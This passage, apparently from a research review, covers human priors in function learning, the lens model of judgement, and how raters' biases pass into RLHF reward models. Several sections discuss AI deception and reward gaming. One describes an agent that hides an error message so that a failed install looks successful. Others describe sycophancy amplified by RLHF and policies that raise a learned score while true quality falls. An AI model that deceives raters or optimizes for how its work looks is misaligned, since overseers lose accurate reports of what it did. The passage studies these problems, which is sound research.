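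Another 40 people saw a sawtooth and a staircase. Many continued the teeth and the steps in a reasonable way, although neither shape is smooth or among the four kinds of function in Lucas and colleagues' model. Standard kernels given the same data did badly. On the sawtooth, for example, the predictions of one of the most flexible kernels quickly fell back to a flat average.

The same study also measured how much people favour simplicity. People gave 200 rankings of seven curves that all fitted the same five points, using four different sets of points. The curve that a standard statistical criterion selects as the best balance of fit and simplicity got 37% of the first places. The function that had produced the points and two curves smoother than the criterion's choice each got between 15% and 18%. The three wigglier curves got few. People therefore tend to prefer curves that are too simple,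 but they disagreed a good deal about which simple curve was best.

That disagreement is a problem for the method, which treats different people's answers as draws from one shared source. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not entirely correct, but accept it because they want to know what people have in common. The groups were also small, and participants saw noise-free curves that stayed on the screen. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may show different biases when they see examples one at a time.

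### Choosing between continuations

In the fourth method, people only choose between two options. The method adapts Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate. The computer keeps a current option, proposes a new one, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that ensures it visits each option in proportion to its probability in the long run. In the version with people, a person's choice between the current and proposed options replaces the rule.

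Suppose a person finds option A plausible to degree $p(A)$ and option B to degree $p(B)$, and chooses between them in proportion:

$$P(\text{choose } B) = \frac{p(B)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

If the chain visits options in proportion to their plausibility, and the computer proposes A and B equally often, then moves from A to B and moves from B to A both happen at a rate proportional to $p(A)\,p(B)/(p(A)+p(B))$. Because these rates are equal, the chain continues to visit the options in the same proportions. The sequence of choices is then a sample of what the person finds plausible. The choice rule is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of plausibility as the score.

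Like iterated learning, the method depends on people choosing options with probability proportional to how plausible they find them. Someone who finds B three times as plausible as A, for example, has to choose B 75% of the time. If they always choose B, the chain will settle on a single favourite and the researcher will overestimate the strength of the preference. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) lists studies that have used the method or closely related ones on facial features, the names of colours, the strength of causes and the moral categories of words.

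In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016) suspected that people understand complicated functions as combinations of simple ones. Their building blocks were lines, repeating waves and smooth curves, which they combined by addition and multiplication. For example, adding a rising line to a wave gives a wave that drifts upward.

The 51 participants saw part of a curve and chose repeatedly between the continuation they had last accepted and a new one. After 30 choices for each curve, the continuations they accepted usually reflected the combination that had generated the curve. Another 51 people did the same with real data on airline passengers, carbon dioxide measurements from a volcano, gym memberships, and Google searches for the band Wham!. They weren't told what the data were, but they also settled on sensible combinations.

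These chains converge to what people expect after seeing a particular curve, which mixes the prior with the evidence of that curve, so they do not measure the prior in the sense of the student experiment. People could also choose only from 14 combinations that the researchers had prepared. A run of 30 choices, of which the researchers analysed the last five, is short for a method whose guarantee holds only in the long term.

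The study's simpler experiments are easier to interpret. In one, 52 people saw 20 curves built from the simple blocks and chose which of three continuations looked best. In 69% of choices they picked the continuation that combined simple blocks, compared with 17% for a flexible alternative that can imitate almost any pattern and 14% for a plain smooth curve. This might only mean that people recognised the kind of function that had produced the curves. So in a further experiment, 65 people chose between the first two methods' continuations of 20 new curves, this time generated from the flexible alternative. They still preferred the combination of simple blocks, by 68% to 32%, although it was now the wrong kind of function.

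When 36 other people drew the missing parts of curves by hand, their extrapolations were also closest to the combinations. But within the range of the data, a plain smooth curve predicted their drawings about as well as the combinations did.

These results conflict with the view that people expect mainly linear relationships. People who see a rising wave expect it to keep both rising and oscillating, and a prior that puts 99% of its weight on straight lines and none on waves cannot describe that expectation. Straight lines seem to be only one of the patterns people use to extrapolate.

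The two findings are compatible if the bias toward lines appears mainly when evidence is poor. The curves in the first of these choice experiments showed 71 closely spaced points without a break, whereas the students in the chains saw 50 separate bars, one at a time. Memory may matter as much as the number of points, since most untrained people in León-Villagrá and Lucas's experiment chose a wave when shown three points that stayed in view. Raters who rely on memory are closer to the students in the chains, but a rater who has seen a clear pattern, such as comments helping in long programs and cluttering short ones, may well apply the whole pattern to new cases.

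### Adaptation or error

A prior that favours rising lines would make sense if most relations people encounter were rising lines. Lucas and colleagues give some reasons to think they are. Many basic relations between force, mass, acceleration and distance are linear or combine linear parts, and taller objects tend to be proportionally wider. But Lucas and colleagues doubt that anyone could check this directly, because a researcher would have to know which pairs of quantities people have paid attention to, perhaps over evolutionary time, and any count would reflect the researcher's own interests.

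In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate how often different types of function relate real-world quantities. They asked Anthropic's Claude 2 to name pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then to write 20 pairs of plausible values for each. They fitted linear, exponential, quadratic and periodic functions to each of the roughly 10,000 resulting data sets and recorded which fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. About 75% were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic. Most of the linear functions had positive slopes and intercepts near zero.

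They then trained a neural network on these data sets to learn a new relation from a few examples. Like people, the network learned rising lines better than falling ones and cyclic relations worst. They compared its predictions with curves that 177 people had drawn through scatter plots in an earlier study. Outside the range of the data, its mean squared error was .022, against .042 for a similar network trained on functions drawn from Lucas and colleagues' prior. Lines have almost 99% of the weight in that prior and 75% in the generated data sets. With the second set of proportions, a quadratic starts about 11 times less likely than a line. If each observation favors the quadratic two to one, it becomes more likely than the line after four observations, instead of the seven needed under Lucas and colleagues' prior.

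This would be good evidence that the human prior is an adaptation if the training problems are typical of the world, because a learner with no human biases built in developed human-like habits from them. But the problems may be typical only of how people write about the world. Claude 2 learned from human text, and people may write most often about the simple relations they can grasp. The request also mentioned a psychologist's function-learning experiment and asked for a target that was predictable from the feature, which may have encouraged tidy relations. Language models may add biases of their own, and *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to look for them with psychologists' methods for studying people.

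Jagadish and colleagues anticipated part of this worry and compared the generated data with 60 real data sets, which showed similar regularities. That comparison is less independent than it appears, because the way they chose inputs favoured linear relations. The real data sets had many inputs, and the researchers kept the one with the highest F-statistic, which measures how well a straight line relates input to output. The count may also have missed some arch-shaped relations, because the quadratic they fitted could only turn at an input of zero.

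A further difficulty is that whether a line rises or falls often depends on how people name the quantities. The same facts can be described as errors falling with practice or as accuracy rising with it. If people prefer to name quantities so that they increase together, a count of named relations will find mostly rising lines, and the preference will have helped create the pattern that seems to justify it.

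Even a prior that matches the world on average is wrong in particular cases. If three quarters of relations are linear, someone who always extends a straight line will be right most of the time but wrong about nearly every relation that changes direction. Thompson and Griffiths (2021) measured the effect of such a mismatch in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*. In their experiment, 1,250 people designed virtual arrowheads by adjusting the length and base width. Of these, 250 only glanced at the previous person's design and reproduced it from memory, in chains of ten. Their designs clustered around a typical arrowhead, which the researchers took as the centre of the prior.

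The other 1,000 people also reproduced the previous design, but could then try out variations on four practice hunts and see how many calories each earned. The best possible design differed between four groups, and the problem was otherwise equally hard. In the group where the best design was closest to the typical arrowhead, people earned 950 calories on average. In the group where it was farthest away, they earned 856. The chains stopped improving after about three generations, at a compromise that the researchers' model describes as

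$$\text{average design} = \mu + b\,(\theta^* - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the typical arrowhead, $\theta^*$ is the best one, and $b$ lies between 0, where only the prior counts, and 1, where only performance does. The estimate of $b$ was about one third for both length and width. Even with accurate feedback on every attempt, then, the chains covered only about a third of the distance from what people expected to what worked. A rater who never learns which answer was better is in the position of the 250 people who only copied, with nothing to pull their judgement away from $\mu$.

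## How people combine several features into one judgement

A program with sixty comments is usually longer than one with twelve, and may also be tidier or come with a more confident explanation. The experiments described so far mostly varied one quantity at a time, so they can't show how a rater weighs these features together. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s by asking people to judge cases described by several cues, such as patients described by test results, and comparing the judgements with the truth. A weighted sum of the cues usually predicts the judgements well, but that doesn't mean people think in weighted sums.

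### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's 1952 lens model describes a judge who wants to know something they cannot see, called the criterion. For a rater, this might be whether a program works. The judge can see only cues, which vary in how closely they are related to the criterion and how heavily the judge relies on them. The judge is accurate to the extent that their reliance on each cue matches how closely it is related to the criterion.

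Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write both sides as weighted sums of the same cues, $X_1$ to $X_k$:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

Here $Y_e$ is the criterion and $Y_s$ is the judgement. The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ describe how the cues relate to the criterion, the weights $\beta_{s,j}$ describe how the judge uses those cues, and each $\varepsilon$ is the part that the sum does not explain.

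Researchers estimate a rater's weights by regression. They show the rater a set of cases, record the marks, and find the weights that minimize the total squared error of the weighted sum. If the marks rise by 0.2 points per comment among programs that are otherwise alike, comments get a weight of 0.2. The rater never has to describe the rule. But the method works poorly when cues go together. If long programs nearly always have many comments, a rater who cares only about length and one who cares only about comments will give almost the same marks.

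Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks.) They report five measures for each task:

| Measure | Meaning | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, $r_a$ | correlation between judgement and criterion | .55 |
| Predictability, $R_e$ | how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion | .79 |
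| Consistency, $R_s$ | how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judgements | .80 |
| Matching, $G$ | correlation between those two weighted sums | .81 |
| Unmodelled agreement, $C$ | correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | .05 |

An equation from 1964 connects them:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

In a regression, the unexplained part is uncorrelated with every cue. The judgement and the criterion can therefore correlate only through their weighted sums, which gives the first term, or through their unexplained parts, which gives the second. With the mean values, the first term is .51 and the second is .02. Their total, .53, is close to the observed .55, but need not equal it, because multiplying averages together doesn't generally give the average of the products.

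### How well a weighted sum predicts the judge

A mean consistency of .80 implies that a weighted sum accounts for about 64% of the variation in a typical judge's answers. In the 27 tasks with expert judges, the mean was .83, or about 69%. Most tasks had only two or three cues, but Karelaia and Hogarth also mention studies in which experts used surprisingly little of the information they had.

A judge can be predictable without being accurate. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists the designs of 31 studies in which judges got no feedback. In one, 13 executives, managers and sales staff used five cues to predict advertising sales for *Time* magazine in 42 cases, and their predictions correlated .75 with actual sales. In another, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy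 slides, and their judgements were almost uncorrelated with how long the patients lived.

Some of the fit may be due to chance. One of the listed studies had five social workers judge 40 psychiatric admissions described by 19 cues. A regression with 19 cues and 40 cases would explain about half the variation in random answers, unless the researchers corrected for this. Fits with many cases and few cues are therefore much better evidence.

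Judges also seem to apply their own rules inconsistently. Researchers test this by replacing the judge with the recovered weighted sum, a procedure called bootstrapping. The sum always gives the same answer for the same cues, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. This averaged .64 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, compared with .55 for the judges. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found that such models outperformed human judges.

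The model's advantage over the judge was .11 for novices but only .01 for experts, who may know things that a weighted sum misses. Karelaia and Hogarth note that a proper test would use new cases, and these averages are not based on new cases. A model can beat the judge because it removes random lapses, and also because it removes any systematic but mistaken reactions to combinations of cues. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to show the judge the same cases twice.

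Training a reward model on many raters' labels resembles bootstrapping on a large scale. In the lens model's terms, it should improve consistency without changing matching, so a mistaken weight that the raters share remains.

### Learning to add and learning to combine

In an additive rule, each cue contributes the same amount whatever the other cues are, whereas in an interaction, the effect of one cue depends on another. With ten cues, an additive rule has ten weights to learn, but there are 45 possible pairwise interactions. A learner also sees fewer examples of any particular combination of cues than of any single cue. We would therefore expect people to learn additive rules more easily.

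There is less direct evidence for this than there is evidence that weighted sums predict judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis includes two relevant experiments from 1969, one by Brehmer on additive and interacting cues and one by Summers and colleagues on interacting cues, but it averages them with the rest. It does compare tasks with different sets of weights. Matching was .91 when all cues mattered equally, .84 when some mattered more, and .80 when each cue outweighed all the lesser ones together. It was .88 with two or three cues and .71 with more. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people may come to a task with simplified expectations and choose strategies that fit those expectations. Such expectations would be a prior over ways of combining cues, and a sum with equal weights would be near its centre.

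Practice improves matching, which averaged .85 in tasks that gave people a chance to learn and .70 in tasks that did not. A rater's work is closer to the second kind. People improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the criterion, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that being told the right answer after each case helped.

People can learn some interactions that are simple to describe, such as the product and "larger of the two" rules in Lucas, Sterling and Kemp's experiment. The rule "detail is good only if the answer is correct" is just as easy to describe, so a rater could hold it despite a general preference for additive rules.

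### Why a good fit does not show additive thinking

The main objection to inferring a rater's rule from a regression is that a weighted sum can closely approximate a rule that is not a sum. Suppose a rater who scores answers out of ten adds three points for detail when an answer is correct but subtracts one when it is wrong, because a detailed wrong answer misleads people more. The table compares these scores with the best additive approximation for a sample with equal numbers of all four types of answer (correct or wrong, detailed or not).

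| Answer | Rater's score | Best additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, detailed | 9 | 8 |
| Correct, brief | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, brief | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, detailed | 1 | 2 |

The additive rule gives six points for correctness and one for detail. Its predictions are never off by more than a point, and it accounts for 90% of the variation in the rater's scores. But it ranks the detailed wrong answer above the brief wrong answer, while the rater ranks the brief one higher.

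The fit can improve while this mistake gets worse. If 90% of the answers are correct, and detail is equally common among right and wrong ones, the best additive rule adds 2.6 points for detail. The rule now accounts for 93% of the variation, but its score for every wrong answer is off by 1.8 points. These errors have little effect on the fit because wrong answers are rare in the sample.

A weighted sum's good fit to raters' judgements excludes some interactive rules. If detail added three points to correct answers and took three from wrong ones, and correct and wrong answers scored the same on average, the best additive rule would give every answer the same score and explain none of the variation. But weighted sums fit well when each cue mostly pushes the judgement in one direction, as it does in many interactive rules, so a good fit can't distinguish those rules from additive ones.

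The low average for $C$ does not refute the objection either. $C$ measures whether the judge and the criterion depart from their weighted sums in the same way. If the criterion really was a sum, a judge who used an interactive rule with perfect consistency would have a $C$ of about zero. Many laboratory papers did not report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them, which was reasonable given how the experimenters had constructed the tasks. $C$ was higher in conditions more like a rater's. It averaged .17 for experts, and .13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, compared with .03 when the experimenter supplied them. The higher values could come from interactions, or from cues that the researchers had not measured.

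Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that their method assumes people process information linearly, and that people may rely on different cues in different cases, which a single set of weights can't represent. A better test of whether raters add cues together would vary the cues independently and estimate the effect of detail separately for correct and wrong answers. If raters do add them, the two effects should be equal.

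Even that test needs care, because the rater may not know which answers are correct. Suppose the rater in the table notices only half of all errors and takes the other wrong answers to be correct. Brief wrong answers then score 4 on average (half get 2 and half get 6), and detailed wrong answers score 5 (half get 1 and half get 9). The rater therefore gives detailed wrong answers higher scores on average, despite believing that detail makes a wrong answer worse. With these numbers, this happens whenever the rater catches fewer than three quarters of the errors.

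*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how the length of a language model's answer affects people's ability to detect errors. When the answer was wrong, people had an estimated 54% chance of responding correctly if it was medium-length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. Length therefore affects whether people notice an error, as well as how much they value an answer they believe is correct.

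### Decomposing preferences between AI outputs

Researchers now use similar regressions to study preferences between AI outputs. Many write the score as a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of measurements of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $w$ is the list of weights. The score difference in the Bradley–Terry model is then $w \cdot (\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B))$, so researchers can estimate the weights from preference labels alone, by regressing the labels on the differences in features between answers $A$ and $B$.

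*MedArena* (2026), which compares language models using clinicians' preferences, adds a skill rating for each model to a weighted sum of style features such as length, lists and bold text. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a weighted sum of 50 features described in words. On HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from Anthropic, "includes educational content" got a weight of 0.283 and "implies a misunderstanding" got −0.215. Both approaches assume that each feature's effect is the same whatever other features are present, so neither can be used to test whether, for example, educational content counts for less in an answer that misunderstands the question.

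A linear score can represent an interaction between the cues a rater sees if its features include combinations of those cues. The scores in the table above equal $2 + 4c - d + 4cd$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer, $d$ is 1 for a detailed one, and each is 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum with the product $cd$ as a third feature. *From Weights to Words* (2026) takes its features from a fixed language model, and these may already encode some such combinations.

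In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) train a network to learn features that all raters share and a personal set of weights for each rater. For a new person, the method only has to learn the weights, and 30 comparisons were enough for good predictions. With ten, it predicted about 70% of preferences correctly, while more flexible non-linear versions did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for so little data.

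These results show that linear weights are an efficient way to model preferences, but they don't show that people combine features this way. The raters in these experiments were artificial. Each one liked or disliked each of 13 features and preferred the answer with the higher total, so their preferences were additive by construction. A further experiment used existing reward models as raters. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also models each user's preferences as a linear combination of features, and many of its experiments used language models to simulate users, because few datasets have several people judging the same pair of answers.

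Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply the lens model to real people. They analyzed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Of the 12 text features they measured, length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, with the other features held constant.

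The weights people gave to different features depended on context. The weight on length rose by 1.4 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.7 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. A linear model of people's choices correctly predicted which of two answers they rated higher about 66% of the time. Gradient boosting, which can learn curved relationships and interactions from the same features, was right only 0.76 percentage points more often.

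A weighted sum captures most of what these 12 features can predict about people's rankings. This is only weak evidence against interactions because, as the table illustrates, an interaction that matters mainly in rare cases hardly changes overall accuracy. The study also could not test whether people value length less in wrong answers, because none of the features measured correctness.

The data also provide little information about any one rater's rule. Participants in lens-model studies made 88 judgements each on average, whereas those in PRISM had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only .02 on average. Simulations showed that the correlation would be about this low even if people's weights differed in stable ways, because there were so few conversations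 per person.

Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that individual features of the HH-RLHF answers have weak effects, but that interactions between features influence preference learning. They studied language models trained on the labels, so the interactions could come from the models as well as from the raters.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) come closest to the rule in the table. They analyzed 128,317 votes from Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two AI models. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured 13 features of style. They let the value of accuracy and style vary with the prompt and the user. For example, a user with average tastes chooses an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time on the average prompt,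 and this rises to 66% on some types of prompt.

But their model adds the effects of accuracy and length. For that average user, the extra length raises an answer's score by 0.39 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 lowers it by 0.29. The longer, less accurate answer should therefore win about 52% of the time. The model also adds 0.39 for the same extra length when the answer scores 2 for accuracy, which is an assumption rather than a finding. Fradkin and colleagues' data could be used to test it, because they contain an accuracy score, a length and a vote for each comparison. Adding the product of accuracy and length to the model would show whether users value length less in inaccurate answers, but not whether users who reward length in a wrong answer noticed the error.

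## How a rater's prior passes into labels and scores

Raters who can't check an answer judge it by an estimate of its quality, and that estimate depends partly on their priors. For example, a user may vote for a long, wrong answer without noticing the error. If we make some assumptions about how raters choose, we can derive what a reward model learns from such labels, but not how large the effect of the priors is in any real reward model.

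### What unlimited labels recover

Write $u(x)$ for the true quality of an answer $x$, meaning how good the rater would think it was if they knew everything it would lead to. The rater has seen how some earlier answers turned out. From those outcomes and their prior they form an estimate, $\hat u(x)$. Suppose they choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but using the estimate:

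$$P = \sigma\big(\hat u(A) - \hat u(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that they prefer A to B. If raters label every pair of answers an unlimited number of times, the share of labels that favour A settles at $P$. The reward model predicts some probability $q$ for the same pair, and training adjusts $q$ to minimize the average loss:

$$-P \log q - (1-P)\log(1-q)$$

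This loss is smallest when $q = P$, so a network flexible enough to fit every pair will predict $P$ exactly. Two different score differences never give the same probability, so the reward model's differences must equal the rater's: $r(A) - r(B) = \hat u(A) - \hat u(B)$. If we hold B fixed and let A be any other answer, we get

$$r(x) = \hat u(x) + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. True quality, $u$, appears nowhere in this calculation. It affects the score only through the outcomes that the rater happens to have seen.

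In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version. In their model, the rater sees only part of what an AI system did, holds some belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever behaviour is better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons then rewards the policy for how good its behaviour looks to the rater. For example, suppose an AI agent fails to install software and hides the error message. A rater who assumes that no error message means success prefers this to a failure with a visible error message. The theorem holds for any belief, so it also covers a rater who expects one variable to rise in a straight line with another.

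Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't really follow this choice rule. They consider it an optimistic assumption and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Ten caveats

A constructed example shows how large the error can get. Let $x$ be the number of caveats in an answer, and let its true quality be $u(x) = 12x - x^2$. Quality rises until there are 6 caveats, then falls as further caveats make the answer harder to find. A rater who knows the true quality of answers with 0 to 4 caveats fits the least-squares line $\hat u(x) = 2 + 8x$ to them.

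| Caveats | True quality | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 | 34 |
| 6 | 36 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 82 |

In the range the rater knows, the line is never off by more than 2 points and accounts for 98% of the variation, so the rater has little reason to doubt it. But at 10 caveats, which is outside that range, the line is off by 62 points.

Multiplying each difference in points by 0.1 and then applying the formula gives the probability of each choice. A rater who knew the true quality would prefer 10 caveats to 6 with probability 0.17, while this rater does so with probability 0.96. The same two raters would prefer 4 caveats to 2 with probabilities 0.77 and 0.83, respectively, so a developer who checked only labels on familiar answers would find little wrong.

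A rater whose estimates lie halfway between the line and the true curve still prefers 10 caveats to 6 with probability 0.69. The rater favours 6 only when the line has less than a third of the weight in their estimates.

The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how raters' estimates change with the number of caveats. The reversal depends on quality falling after the peak. If quality kept rising but more slowly, the rater would overrate long lists of caveats but still rank them correctly.

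### More labels and more raters

The share of labels that favour 10 caveats will differ from 0.96 by chance, typically by about 2 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.2 points with 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore brings the share closer to 0.96, not to 0.17.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of bias in only some of the labels. They are concerned that stressful working conditions change what raters prefer, but the same algebra applies to a prior. Suppose unbiased raters choose A with probability $p_0$, and a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters whose probability is higher by $\delta$. The overall probability is then $p_0 + f\delta$, however many labels there are. If 20% of labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A, the overall probability rises from 50% to 53%, which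 shifts the score difference by 0.12 in A's favour. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of producing A are then about 3.3 times what they would be without the bias. These numbers are illustrative too, and the paper has no measurements of the effect in RLHF raters.

They also distinguish a bias in the average from a correlation between raters. If raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group correlate at 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average less certain but doesn't bias it. A bias in the average remains even when raters are independent.

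Biased raters can tip the labels even when they are a minority. Suppose some raters extend the line in the caveats example and the others know the true curve. The first group chooses 10 caveats 96% of the time, while the second chooses 6 only 83% of the time, because they see a smaller difference between the two options. The labels will favour 10 caveats overall if 42% of raters extend the line.

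When raters disagree, the score may not match anyone's estimate. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two raters, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot, and pooled their labels without recording which rater gave each one. A model trained as if the labels came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater wanted. In a similar simulation with text, one rater liked short sentences and the other long ones, and the trained model produced many medium-length sentences. The result $r = \hat u + c$ therefore applies to raters who share an estimate and is at best an approximation for a mixed pool.

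### What training does with the score

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write any number of caveats from 0 to 10, and the reward model has learned the rater's line, scaled by 0.1 as before. The formula for the optimal policy gives these averages:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Caveats | Rater's estimate | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 42 | 25 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 57 | 27 |
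| 1 | 9.2 | 75 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 10.0 | 82 | 20 |

Light training improves the answers because it mostly moves the policy away from using too few caveats. Heavier training keeps raising the rater's estimate, but true quality falls below its starting level. If the reward model had learned true quality, training with $\beta = 0.25$ would have raised the average to about 35. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a similar pattern in synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the learned reward kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model had begun to fall.

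Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general condition under which training makes a behaviour more common. Their example is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. When training pressure is weak, the behaviour becomes more common if, among the answers the starting model would give, those that show it score higher on average than those that don't. When the pressure is strong, a few answers with extremely high scores can determine the outcome. Training can't amplify a behaviour, such as writing ten caveats, if the starting model never shows it.

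A behaviour can win most comparisons and still get the lower average score, because the score depends on the average log-odds of winning. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the agreeing answers score lower. A few cases that raters find obvious can therefore outweigh a mild bias in most labels. A large enough average log-odds guarantees a higher score even if the reward model has some error. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough.

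Shapira and colleagues tested how reward model scores affect sycophancy, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others.

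This is good evidence that biased scores produce biased behaviour, but weaker evidence of where the bias came from. Raters may enjoy agreement or find it supportive, or they may share the user's mistaken belief and think the answer that agrees with it is correct.

### Why labels cannot separate values from biases

The same ambiguity affects the caveats example. Three quite different raters would prefer 10 caveats to 6 with probability 0.96, and would agree on every other pair as well:

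| What the rater wants | How the rater judges | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that turn out well | Extends a straight line too far | Correct the bias |
| As many caveats as possible | Accurately | Perhaps respect the preference |
| As few caveats as possible | Reads the rating scale backwards | Reverse the labels |

Since the labels are identical, collecting more of them can't reveal which rater produced them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including mistakes). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, such as one that produces the same behaviour no matter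 what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour and is barely more complicated. An even simpler account is that people want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes. That account counts every bias as a value, as a standard reward model does when it treats the rater's estimate as the thing to maximize.

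Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language it uses. But more observations don't remove the ambiguity, even if they cover the same person in many different situations. Showing raters how the answers turned out would let us distinguish the rater who extends a line from the one who likes caveats only if we assume that people's informed choices are closer to what they want. Most people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from the labels. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

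Developers can also put assumptions of this kind into the reward model itself. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each of several named behaviours, using preferences from Gemma, an AI model that was following the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, although the constitution discourages it. The paper then fitted a second version that did not allow positive weights on undesirable behaviours. The labels alone could not have justified that constraint, because it depends on a judgement about which behaviours are undesirable.

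To learn why raters reward sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues suggest comparing labels from the people who wrote the prompts with labels from other people. If raters reward agreement because they share the user's mistaken belief, the bias should be stronger when the prompt's writer labels the answers than when someone else does. If they reward agreement because it seems kind to the user, changing the labeller should matter less. Shapira and colleagues offer the first prediction as a conjecture and did not test it.

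### What the score means depends on the choice rule

A reward model can also misread raters who have no false beliefs, if they choose by a different rule from the one the developer assumed. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied people who compare short segments of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving. Developers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the one with less regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

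$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from that point on.

In one of the paper's examples, the first segment shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −5 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The summed rewards are then 0 for the first segment and −5 for the second, so the usual rule favours the first. The first segment has a regret of 100, because the car started out safe and can no longer avoid the crash, while the second has a regret of 0, because a scrape was the best the car could do.

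Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between segments in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned under the regret model also tended to produce better policies. A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes summed reward. The learned function then measures how each action compares with the best available one, but the developer uses it as a reward.

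The rules agree on two complete answers to the same prompt if nothing that matters happens afterwards, because both answers start from the same point and neither continues. They can disagree when a rater judges part of a longer task, such as an AI agent's first hour of work on a program. A rater who judges by regret then has to estimate how well the rest of the task could go, and a prior can affect the label through that estimate. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognize the best decisions, which is less true of people who lack expertise.

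### When the score is the logarithm of a prior

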